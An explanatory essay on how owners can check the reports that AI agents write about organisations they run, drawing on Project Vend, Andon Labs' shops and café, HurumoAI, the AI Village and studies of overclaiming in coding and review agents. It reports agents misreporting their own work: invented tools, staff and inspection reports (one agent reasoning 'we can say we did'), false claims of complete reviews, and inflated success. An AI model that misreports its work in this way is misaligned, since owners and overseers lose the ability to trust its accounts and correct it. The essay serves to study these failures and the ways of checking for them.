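# Who checks the reports an AI writes about an organisation it runs

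## Reports, records and reviewers when an AI runs the operation

When an AI system runs a business, a department or a laboratory, the people responsible for it often learn what happened only from reports that the same system writes. Suppose the owner of a small online coffee shop has an AI run it day to day, choosing the stock, ordering from suppliers, setting prices, answering customers and issuing refunds. Every Monday the AI sends the owner a one-page report. This week it reports that sales were £4,200, that a late delivery has arrived, that it compared three suppliers before renewing the contract for beans, and that it has answered every complaint. The owner has another job and looks at nothing else. If one of those statements is wrong, the owner will find out only if a customer, the bank or the tax office gets in touch.

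Companies have tried having an AI run a real shop. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, having Claude run a small office vending machine. In software work, programmers already commonly hand a task to an AI, do something else and come back to a report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that this report then becomes the main account of what has changed and the basis for deciding what to do next.

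### The terms

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little human direction. Definitions vary, but according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) they tend to include autonomy, the pursuit of goals and the ability to carry out long, complex tasks. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating to other agents.

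A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that turns that text into actions. It passes messages to the model, runs the tools the model calls and usually writes the log. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "scaffolding" for nearly the same thing.

An AI-run organisation is a business, department or laboratory in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions. OpenAI sets a higher bar for the last of its five stages of AI development, which *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes as systems that can function as entire organisations. The coffee shop does not need AI that advanced. A person still owns it, supplies the money and can close it.

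The Monday page is a work report, an agent's account to people of what it did and what resulted. Yang and colleagues call each checkable statement in a report a claim, and the page contains at least four: the sales figure, the delivery, the three suppliers and the complaints. A reader can check the report against the record, which is the step-by-step log of the run, but the coffee shop's owner has never opened it.

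### From action to decision

The events behind the claim about the three suppliers began the previous Wednesday, when the model produced a request to open a supplier's price list. The harness fetched the page and passed its text back to the model. Later the model produced an order, and the harness sent it. The supplier records the order for its own purposes, and the bank does the same for the shop's payment. But nobody the owner deals with has a record of whether the agent looked at one price list or three.

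The harness also kept a log during the run, and researchers disagree about how far to trust it. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) consider it the one account that the agent does not narrate, because the surrounding software records each tool call as the agent makes it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trust it less. They argue in *Hearsay* that the harness drove the run, so its log is a party's account of its own conduct, and they take their title from the courtroom rule about such accounts. The two views are compatible, because the log is a fair check on the model's prose, since the model does not write the log, but it cannot check the harness.

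The log also contains text from more than one source. Dai and colleagues distinguish between the agent's own words, which they call narration, the tool output that the harness records, and anything an outside party wrote. A reader who searches the coffee shop's log for "three suppliers" may be reassured to find the phrase even if it appears only in the agent's narration, which is weaker evidence than three fetched price lists.

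When a model runs the operation, it also writes the report. With older kinds of automation, an engineer designs the display that people rely on, such as a gauge or a list of events. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that an agent's plan, commentary and closing summary are instead text generated by the same process whose behaviour they describe.

The report's final reader may be the owner, or another agent that takes over the work in a fresh session with only the earlier notes. Readers seldom write anything down, so there is no record that the owner looked at the sales figure and skipped the rest. The owner then replies that it was a good week and that the agent should rent more storage. This decision is the only thing anyone on the human side has written. The agent acts on it, and the process starts again.

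### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An owner who doubts the Monday report might be asking whether it is true, whether it is complete, whether someone has altered the record behind it, or whether the person who checked it is independent. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

Checking whether a claim is true means comparing it with the record. If the log contains one price list, the claim about three is an overclaim, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* as a statement in a work report that the agent's own record contradicts. They point out that this test needs no theory of the agent's intentions and does not depend on whether the work turned out well. The claim about the bean contract can be false even if the contract is a bargain. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go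 further than the records can support, such as "Customers like the new blend" when the log holds only two friendly emails. They add that a lack of support does not prove a claim false.

Every sentence on the page could be true even if the agent left out that it refunded the same customer eleven times. A page that covers a week has to leave out nearly everything, so any summary would fail a test that only counted omissions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies to AI a more useful test from the common law of agency, the body of rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. The person acting must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the other party would wish to have or that are material to the job, which would include the eleven refunds.

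The record itself can also have gaps. The word "completeness" is best reserved for the property that everything that happened is in the record, so a log that leaves out a refund is incomplete. Auditors pair completeness with occurrence, the property that the events in the record really took place. A log with an invented refund fails that test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) takes both terms from ISA 315, an international auditing standard.

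Integrity is a separate property, which means that the entries have not changed since they were written. Hadfield and Koh warn that without sturdy record-keeping, AI agents might erase or falsify their records, and engineers have good tools against such changes. In a hash chain, for example, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who holds a trustworthy copy of the chain's end can detect a later edit. Dai and colleagues call such protections seals. A seal proves only that the log is the same as when the harness wrote it. If the harness recorded something false, or never recorded the eleventh refund, every check on the seal still passes.

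A tamper-proof log can still omit actions, which vendors who advertise such logs invite customers to overlook. Zhao and colleagues give a short argument for why stronger tamper-proofing cannot help. In one possible history of the shop, the agent issued ten refunds and the harness logged all ten. In another, the agent issued eleven and the harness logged the same ten. The two logs are identical, including their signatures, so someone who has only the log cannot tell which history is real and should not certify that the shop issued ten refunds.

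Telling them apart requires a second writer, which is a process or party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same events. Zhao and colleagues describe an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm has three sets of records, kept by the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. At one point the agent's log passes verification but lists three emails, while the gateway's record lists four. An auditor finds the discrepancy by reconciliation, which means checking each of two separately written records for entries missing from the other. The auditor cannot yet blame the agent, because a person might have sent the fourth email from the same account. In the coffee shop, the bank can serve as a second writer for the refunds, but the price lists have none unless the owner arranges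 one.

A reviewer whom the owner pays to check these records is independent if the party under review does not control the reviewer's findings, pay, access or information. People usually think of pay and can overlook information. An honest accountant who sees only the files that the agent picks out is not independent in this sense, however good the files look. The party under review may also include more than the AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "singular governance" for deployments in which one organisation sets the objectives and permissions of every agent and controls the systems they run on. Many deployments fit this description. A lender or customer who is shown the agents' logs by such an organisation has to ask about the organisation as well as the software. Zhao and colleagues count the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party,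 and treat the auditor's independence as a separate matter, which they leave aside. That separation is sensible because even good records are of little use if the reviewer's fee depends on the findings.

Some claims, such as "Customer service is under control", are too vague for any of these checks. An auditable claim specifies its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether it is true. For the shop, such a claim might be that the owner approved every refund above £50 in March before the money left. Comparing the bank's list of payments with a list of approvals that the agent cannot edit would settle it, and one refund above £50 without prior approval would disprove it.

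### The owner and the manager

Almost all of this predates AI. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with Adam Smith's complaint that company directors, being "managers rather of other people's money than of their own", do not watch over it as partners watch over theirs. Economists call the owner the principal and the manager the agent, a use of "agent" much older than the one in computing. Agency costs are the losses that arise because the two want different things, plus the expense of supervision.

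The central problem is an information gap, which Kolt divides into a part before the work and a part after it. A job candidate knows their own weaknesses better than the employer does. Later, the employer struggles to tell whether the employee did the job well, because direct observation costs too much and performance figures can mislead. The gap widens with the manager's expertise, which is often the reason for hiring a manager. A poor month at the shop might come from bad buying or bad weather, and the person who did the buying is best placed to say which.

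The manager's report therefore informs the owner, but the owner also uses it to judge the manager, so a manager who has had a bad week has a reason to describe it favourably. Some remedies are legal. Human agents have a duty to act honestly and to keep and render accounts, and Kolt notes that the agent must show that the disclosure was sufficient. Other remedies involve dividing the work. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk survive partly because some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. Bookkeeping applies the same idea to payments, where one person approves a payment, another makes it, and the approval goes into a separate record.

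### What changes when the manager is an AI

An AI manager does not remove the problem, although software has no salary to protect and no dislike of work. Hadfield and Koh set out the argument that monitoring and enforcement become unnecessary if designers can build agents that do not shirk. They do not rely on it, because designers cannot be sure what goal a trained model is pursuing. Kolt adds that the trouble with AI agents is often competence rather than motive, so an agent can send the owner a false report without gaining anything by it. A bonus or the threat of dismissal, which would influence a human manager, may not influence an agent. The legal duty to disclose what one knows is also hard to apply when nobody can say what a model "knows".

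An AI agent also produces far more to check, and produces it faster. Suppose the shop's agent makes 3,000 tool calls in a day and the owner spends ten seconds on each. Checking them would take more than eight hours, so using the agent would save the owner little or no time. Kolt cites three other legal scholars, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, on the circularity of asking people to supervise systems that are meant to outperform people. Other AI agents could do the monitoring instead. Kolt thinks this is promising but possibly dangerous, because the monitors share the weaknesses of the agents they monitor, and because people who trust the monitoring will rely on the agents more, so a failure will do wider damage.

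The second change is that one system both acts and keeps the log. An AI manager has an advantage over a human one because it leaves a transcript of every letter it opens and every price it looks up, so an owner can, in principle, check whether it compared three suppliers. But in a shop with human staff, several people record and remember what happened, such as the cashier, the stock clerk and the driver who signs for deliveries, and their accounts conflict when one of them is wrong. If agents in one harness do all those jobs, the accounts come from one source. Zhao and colleagues observe that an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default. Payments and emails pass through someone else's system, but the log may be the only record of what the agent read or which files it deleted on its own machine.

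An owner can try to restore the old division of labour by appointing one agent as manager, another as bookkeeper and a third as reviewer. If all three run on the same model, the separation that Fama and Jensen described exists mainly in name. Hadfield and Koh expect copies of one agent, within a firm and across firms, to make correlated mistakes that do not cancel out. A model that mistakes a supplier's credit note for an invoice when buying beans may well repeat the mistake when keeping the books and when reviewing them.

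When the manager agent passes the complaints to a helper agent, it relies on the helper's own work report for the outcome, so part of the Monday page becomes a summary of a summary. Kolt asks whether such a helper should answer only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human at the top. If it answers only to the manager agent, the owner sees the manager agent's account of each complaint but not the helper's.

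## What happened in businesses run by AI agents

Since 2025, a few companies and one journalist have put AI agents in charge of real ventures about the size of the imaginary coffee shop. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, set up most of these ventures, and much of what the public knows about the agents' mistakes comes from the company itself.

### The vending machine in Anthropic's office

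The first business was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, staff named the agent in charge Claudius, and it ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers on Slack, the office messaging service. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius kept notes, such as balances and expected cash flow, and consulted them later.

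For a time Claudius told customers to send their payments to a Venmo account it had made up. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address. In the morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

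The episode ended after Claudius made a false entry in its notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team. According to the notes, Claudius learnt at the meeting that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place, but Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to work. Anyone who had checked the explanation against the notes would have found that they matched, because the same model had written both.

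The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, then began offering them again within days. An owner who had read only the announcement would have thought the problem was solved.

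Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the two companies used newer models and gave Claudius software for tracking customers, orders and the cost of its stock. They opened machines in New York and London and appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Claudius had to report to Cash in a Slack channel for the two agents.

The messages in that channel were unreliable even about simple numbers. In one, Cash gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, when the correct gap was $12,350.80. After one conversation that ran for nearly thirteen hours, the agents were congratulating each other on an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although the business had machines on only two.

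After Cash took over as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. A report with only those two figures would have been true and encouraging. But over the same period, Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. The business became more profitable, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened in spite of Cash. It notes that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model.

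Fixed procedures helped more. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer waits but more realistic promises. People also kept control of purchases and sometimes had to step in. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, Claudius believed one employee's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted. It then announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual head of the business, and the project's overseers had to reverse the appointment.

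### Invented tools, colleagues and documents

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes several false statements by the agents that ran the machines. In nearly all the cases the company classes as deception, an agent made something up to please a customer.

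One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, told co-founder Axel Backlund that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart and stop before the final click, but it had no such tool. When Backlund challenged it, the agent supplied the tool's name, a list of its inputs and a sample command. After he threatened to shut it down, it offered to stop using the tool but never admitted that the tool did not exist.

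Another agent, running on a smaller OpenAI model, told the other co-founder, Lukas Petersson, that a four-person team reviewed its prices in a documented and regularly audited process. When he asked who they were, it gave four names. Petersson also asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent replied with a link, an inspection date and a list of findings, and said it had emailed him the file. In its reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, it had noted that it could not send email and then written, "But we can say we did."

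The founders caught these inventions because they had built the system and knew which tools and colleagues the agent had. A newcomer would have had no obvious reason to doubt the inspection report. But Petersson had asked for a document he knew did not exist, so the case is weak evidence of how often an agent invents paperwork when nobody asks for it.

Staff at Andon Labs read almost every exchange with customers, and other AI models scan the rest of the agents' output. To save money, Andon Labs shows these monitors only a short stretch of messages at a time. It acknowledges that the monitors often cannot tell whether an agent is telling the truth, so it periodically has a reasoning model examine much longer stretches.

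Agents sometimes reported bad news. One ran a "happy hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. After someone asked whether the business could afford this, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert reporting costs of about $493,345 and revenue of $40. The alert also listed a customer's purchase of store credit as a $1,000 "cash injection". In the messages Andon Labs published, the agent had let that customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, so probably no cash came in.

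### The machine at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic invited the Wall Street Journal to try a newer version of Claudius in the paper's newsroom. The Journal's article, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), which To Vima republished, reports that the agent had the job for three weeks and describes the business as bankrupt. The original headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars.

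Customers made most of the false statements here. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes a passage in which Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a plainly fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging. All prices then dropped to zero. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* says another employee showed Claudius a PDF "proving" that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a mission to spread fun. Within days, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for "marketing purposes".

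If Claudius had reported that it cut its prices to comply with a company rule, that would not have been an overclaim, because the record contained a message about such a rule. An owner would have had to ask the newspaper's management whether the rule existed. The journalists knew it didn't because they were tricking Claudius. Anthropic had invited them to attack the system, so the losses are a poor guide to how Claudius would have done with ordinary customers.

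### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to running a shop, Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras.

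Visitors and staff could see many of Luna's mistakes for themselves. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on sale. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. It told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it does not, and that Luna had signed the lease, although the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. It also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop had not yet made a profit when The Next Web wrote about it.

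Two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, when Luna was offline and the employee on duty had no authority to take payment. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which it sometimes did not reply and sent payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken. When recruiting staff, Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless applicants asked. One employee told the newsletter Sources that Luna revealed this only towards the end of her telephone interview (*What happens when AI runs a store*).

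About two weeks after the opening, someone on the discussion site Hacker News asked for logs that would separate Luna's decisions from those of people. The reply was a blog post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, which contained no logs. According to the post, Luna made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and no person had approved its recent orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards beforehand. Andon Labs could have tested the claim about the orders by publishing its own messages to Luna from that week.

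The shop dismissed a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it issued warnings and arranged training without taking contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended ending the contract. People at Andon Labs, which formally employs all the staff, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, a less detailed account, adds that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after more guidance.

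People at Andon Labs started the dismissal process and made the final decision, so "an AI fired a worker" is a poor summary. Someone who read only Luna's recommendation would not learn that the company had raised the matter. The dismissal is also a reason for caution about broader claims of autonomy. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Petersson was describing Andon's ventures as businesses without human decision-makers.

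### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona the lease of a café in Stockholm. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona negotiated with suppliers, bought the stock and hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* adds that the agent arranged the electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food and outdoor seating.

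Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account of what went wrong. Mona, the AI agent, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

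Mona's application for outdoor seating included a sketch it had generated without having seen the street, and the police sent the application back for revision. When Mona made mistakes with orders, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison objects that none of these people had agreed to take part in the experiment, and he wants a person to check any action that affects outsiders. In effect, the police and the suppliers did some unpaid checking for Andon Labs.

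Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that the café also has a large screen showing its revenue and balance in real time. If the figures come directly from the till and the bank, the screen is a better source on the café's finances than anything Mona writes, though it would not show that the tomatoes were the wrong kind.

### HurumoAI

The journalist Evan Ratliff went further than Andon Labs and staffed almost all of a company, HurumoAI, with agents. They included a co-chief executive called Kyle, a technology chief called Ash, and heads of marketing and personnel. Their main task was to create an app. Ratliff documented the results in his podcast, *Shell Game*, and *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) summarises them.

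Ash once gave Ratliff a detailed report that mobile performance had risen by 40%, although nobody had done any development work. Kyle invented a Stanford degree for itself and claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Ratliff estimated, from his impression of running the company, that 10% of what the agents told him was "completely made up". Researchers have since measured false reports by comparing agents' claims with their logs.

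When an agent made something up, the false statement also entered its memory, and the agent later recalled it as fact. If Ash's 40% gain had entered memory this way, the next month's report could have cited it as an established result, and a reader might have taken the agreement between the two reports as confirmation.

An Andon Labs agent called Vendo made a similar mistake in its notes while buying supplies for a Fortune conference. Lichtenberg reports that it received so many requests that it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

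Ratliff found that he had more work as the only human executive, because he constantly had to check whether the agents' work was real. The agents did produce a working prototype within three months when he gave them a highly structured environment. The resulting app has some users, but the company has not made any money.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several developers pursue open-ended goals. The agents share a group chat, and each has its own computer and internet access. The project isn't a business, but its agents have promoted products and run an online shop. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky collects the self-serving falsehoods that the project's staff noticed.

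In one two-week period, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up information. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Some of the emails promoted a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, replied and declined. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had refused but had still "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from the charity and understood it correctly. Its memory contained both the rejection and the other agent's claim of validation.

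In another case, an agent reported that it had sent marketing emails and set up pages for its online shop, but a fan wrote in to say that it had done neither. OpenAI's o3 announced that it had won a vote to stay on as leader of a project, but another agent counted the votes and found that nine of the thirteen were against it. Agents also reported faults that did not exist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed software bugs for its own trouble with clicking buttons and gave up.

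Tekofsky declines to call these statements lies. The project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, and its staff had never seen an agent state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. She thinks some of the errors look like an agent holding two contradictory beliefs without noticing. She suspects that o3 instead fills gaps with placeholder data and later forgets that the data is fake. Her caution is reasonable, although the Andon Labs agent with the invented inspection report came much closer to stating an intention to lie. Someone who relies on the reports has the same practical problem in either case.

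### Skyfall AI's plan

Skyfall AI, a start-up that emerged publicly in July 2026, wants to test an AI chief executive on an existing company. It plans to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the acquisition documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall was still planning the purchase when PYMNTS published *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* on 23 July 2026.

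Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue within six months and promises to document the experiment publicly, including failures. Bank statements and tax filings could show whether revenue doubled, so that will be fairly easy to check. It will be harder to check how much the AI did by itself, as it was at Luna's shop, unless Skyfall also publishes what its staff told the AI to do.

### How the errors came to light

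In most of these ventures, people discovered the agent's false statements or omissions when they saw evidence outside its account. Customers waited for goods, baristas unpacked eggs they couldn't cook, and Anthropic watched the value of Claudius's shop fall. Ratliff and the founders of Andon Labs recognised other fabrications because they already knew the facts. Without such evidence or knowledge, problems could last for months, as they did with Luna's forgotten attendance policy.

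These cases are anecdotes from small ventures, and the people who ran them had reasons to publicise them. Andon Labs makes its money by testing agents, and it wrote when announcing its safety report that it intended to publish "alarming incidents" periodically (Andon Labs, 2025). Petersson also promotes the idea of companies run by AI, and he told Fortune that he didn't think humans could do much better with the vending machine. Anthropic sells the models that ran most of these businesses, while Ratliff and the Journal had stories to tell. Profit was also not always the priority. The human store lead at Andon Market told Axios, "We're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

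Stories like these are more often about memorable failures and surprising successes than uneventful weeks, so readers cannot tell from them how often an agent's reports are wrong. The stories also include only the errors that someone noticed, and the coffee shop's owner might never notice a false claim about three suppliers.

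## How often agents' reports about their own work are wrong

To measure how often agents' reports are wrong, researchers need a set of runs chosen before anyone knows how they turned out, and a record of each run to compare with its report. Since late 2025, several teams have done this, while others have counted users' complaints. Almost all of this research is about agents that write software or read documents.

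### Reviews with unread files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Three concern code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a company's infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. In another, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs, and in the last it turns 519 documents from a software team's backlog into a plan for the team's next few weeks.

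The tasks were feasible, and nobody pressured the agents to lie. Even the largest collection filled only about three-quarters of what the commercial model with the smallest limit could take in at once. The instructions also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, so it had an obvious place to mention any files it had skipped.

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times each on every task. Eight were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, which ran in their developers' own harnesses. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

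To work out which files an agent had opened, the researchers listed every line of text that appears in only one file of the collection. They counted a file as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of a tool called by the agent or by a helper agent working for it. The file's name alone did not count. The test is generous, because one unique line is enough even for a very long file, and a program can apply it without any judgement by an AI model.

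When an agent had left files untouched, an AI judge compared the agent's final message and brief with the list of those files. Each run received one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | The agent saw at least one unique line from every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Admission | The agent missed files and disclosed that its review was partial | 152 | 13.3% |
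| Omission | The agent missed files and did not mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% |
| Overclaim | The agent missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the runs. Omissions and overclaims, which Smyth and colleagues call "misleading", made up 80.4% of the 774 incomplete reviews. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

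The models also misled in different ways. In its 61 incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 5 admitted 25 times that it hadn't read everything and claimed 36 times that it had. Grok-4.6, from xAI, made that false claim only 8 times, but 54 times it didn't mention that its review was incomplete.

In the most extreme example the researchers describe, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Some of the omissions were harder to recognise. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 files of the payments service. This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. An agent can compile a file (convert it into a form that a computer can run) without seeing what is in it. A reader without technical knowledge would probably have thought that the agent had read every file.

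To see whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted 15 defects in the files, including a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. This is a correlation, since the two groups contained different mixes of tasks and models, but unread lines are a plausible explanation. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

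Agents that admitted a gap missed even more of the defects (76.8%). Many of these admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were especially hard to find. An honest report therefore isn't evidence of a thorough review, though readers can take it as a warning that the agent may have missed something.

OverclaimBench also misses some false statements. When the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, in some of its reports the model approved the proof and described a corrected version of the step. It also claimed in these reports that every step was justified, although the faulty step had no justification and was the only such step. The model had opened the file, so the touch test would not have caught the false claim.

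A second experiment, with 1,200 runs across six of the models, tested how passing work to helpers affects an agent's review. In half the runs the researchers told the agent to give substantial parts of the review to helper agents, and in the other half they forbade this. With helpers, 195 of 600 reviews were incomplete and agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 342 of 600 and 49.9% without helpers.

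But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Across all runs, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, so agents with helpers would have misled a reader less often, but they almost never disclosed a gap when there was one.

These percentages come from demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections, with the evidence for some defects spread over several files, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. The AI judge's verdicts were stable. It assessed every incomplete review eight times and gave the same verdict each time in 91.1% of cases.

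### Reports that programmers received

Yang and colleagues examined reports that coding agents had given programmers during ordinary work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations that the programmers had agreed to log publicly. The researchers picked 500 sessions at random and took at most one report from each. Some sessions had no suitable report, which left 435 reports. One researcher checked each report's claims against the log of the preceding work, and a second verified the results.

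At least one unfaithful claim was found in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The count includes claims that went beyond what the log supported, but an agent's failure to run a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

The true share among these reports could be higher, since the researchers kept a report in the total even when they could not tell from the log whether some of its claims were true. They do not present the figure as an estimate for SWE-chat as a whole. A session with many reports contributed only one, and people who log their work publicly tend to be early adopters.

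To classify the false claims, they used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of these, misreported a number, an action or the result of a check in 13.3%, given a faulty technical explanation in 12.4%, and credited work to the wrong place or version in 8.3%. A few claims fell into more than one category. The percentages cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so unnoticed errors may be of different kinds.

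Just under half of the overstatements were about work that was only partly finished. One agent, asked to add a drop-down menu to a web page, said that all the changes were in place when some of the page's controls still had plain text boxes. In other cases, agents promised that something would work under conditions they had not dealt with. One agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested 100 results at a time.

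The rest treated a narrow check as proof of a broader result. One agent tested a plug-in with a substitute for its host program, then assured the user that the plug-in would start normally. It froze when the user tried it.

In these cases the agent had done some real work. A user who checked for changed files or passing tests would have found them, and might have believed the rest of the report. One agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" after a health check passed, but the check had run on the previous version.

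Correcting a false claim took users an average of 4.3 further turns. The median was three, and a tenth of cases took about nine or more. The agents' recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6. This excludes the time users spent reading and typing between replies, so the corrections took users longer than that.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages about these cases, compared with 17.9% of a random sample of messages from other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction may have been with software that still did not work rather than with the report.

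### What users complain about

A much larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 20,574 sessions with coding agents between September 2024 and April 2026. The researchers used an AI model to find episodes in which a programmer objected to something the agent had done. They then used the model to check each episode against the conversation, which reduced 29,896 candidates to 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

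Of the recorded objections, 22.58% concerned an inaccurate report by the agent about its own work. The share of sessions containing such a report may differ, because a session could contribute several objections or none. Typically, an agent said that a feature was finished or an upload had succeeded, and the user replied that this was not true.

These complaints made up 26.66% of the episodes with command-line agents and 20.36% of those with agents inside a code editor. People tend to give command-line agents larger tasks and watch them less closely, which is also how the coffee shop's owner uses an agent. However, the two groups also used different agents for different work, so closer supervision may not explain the gap.

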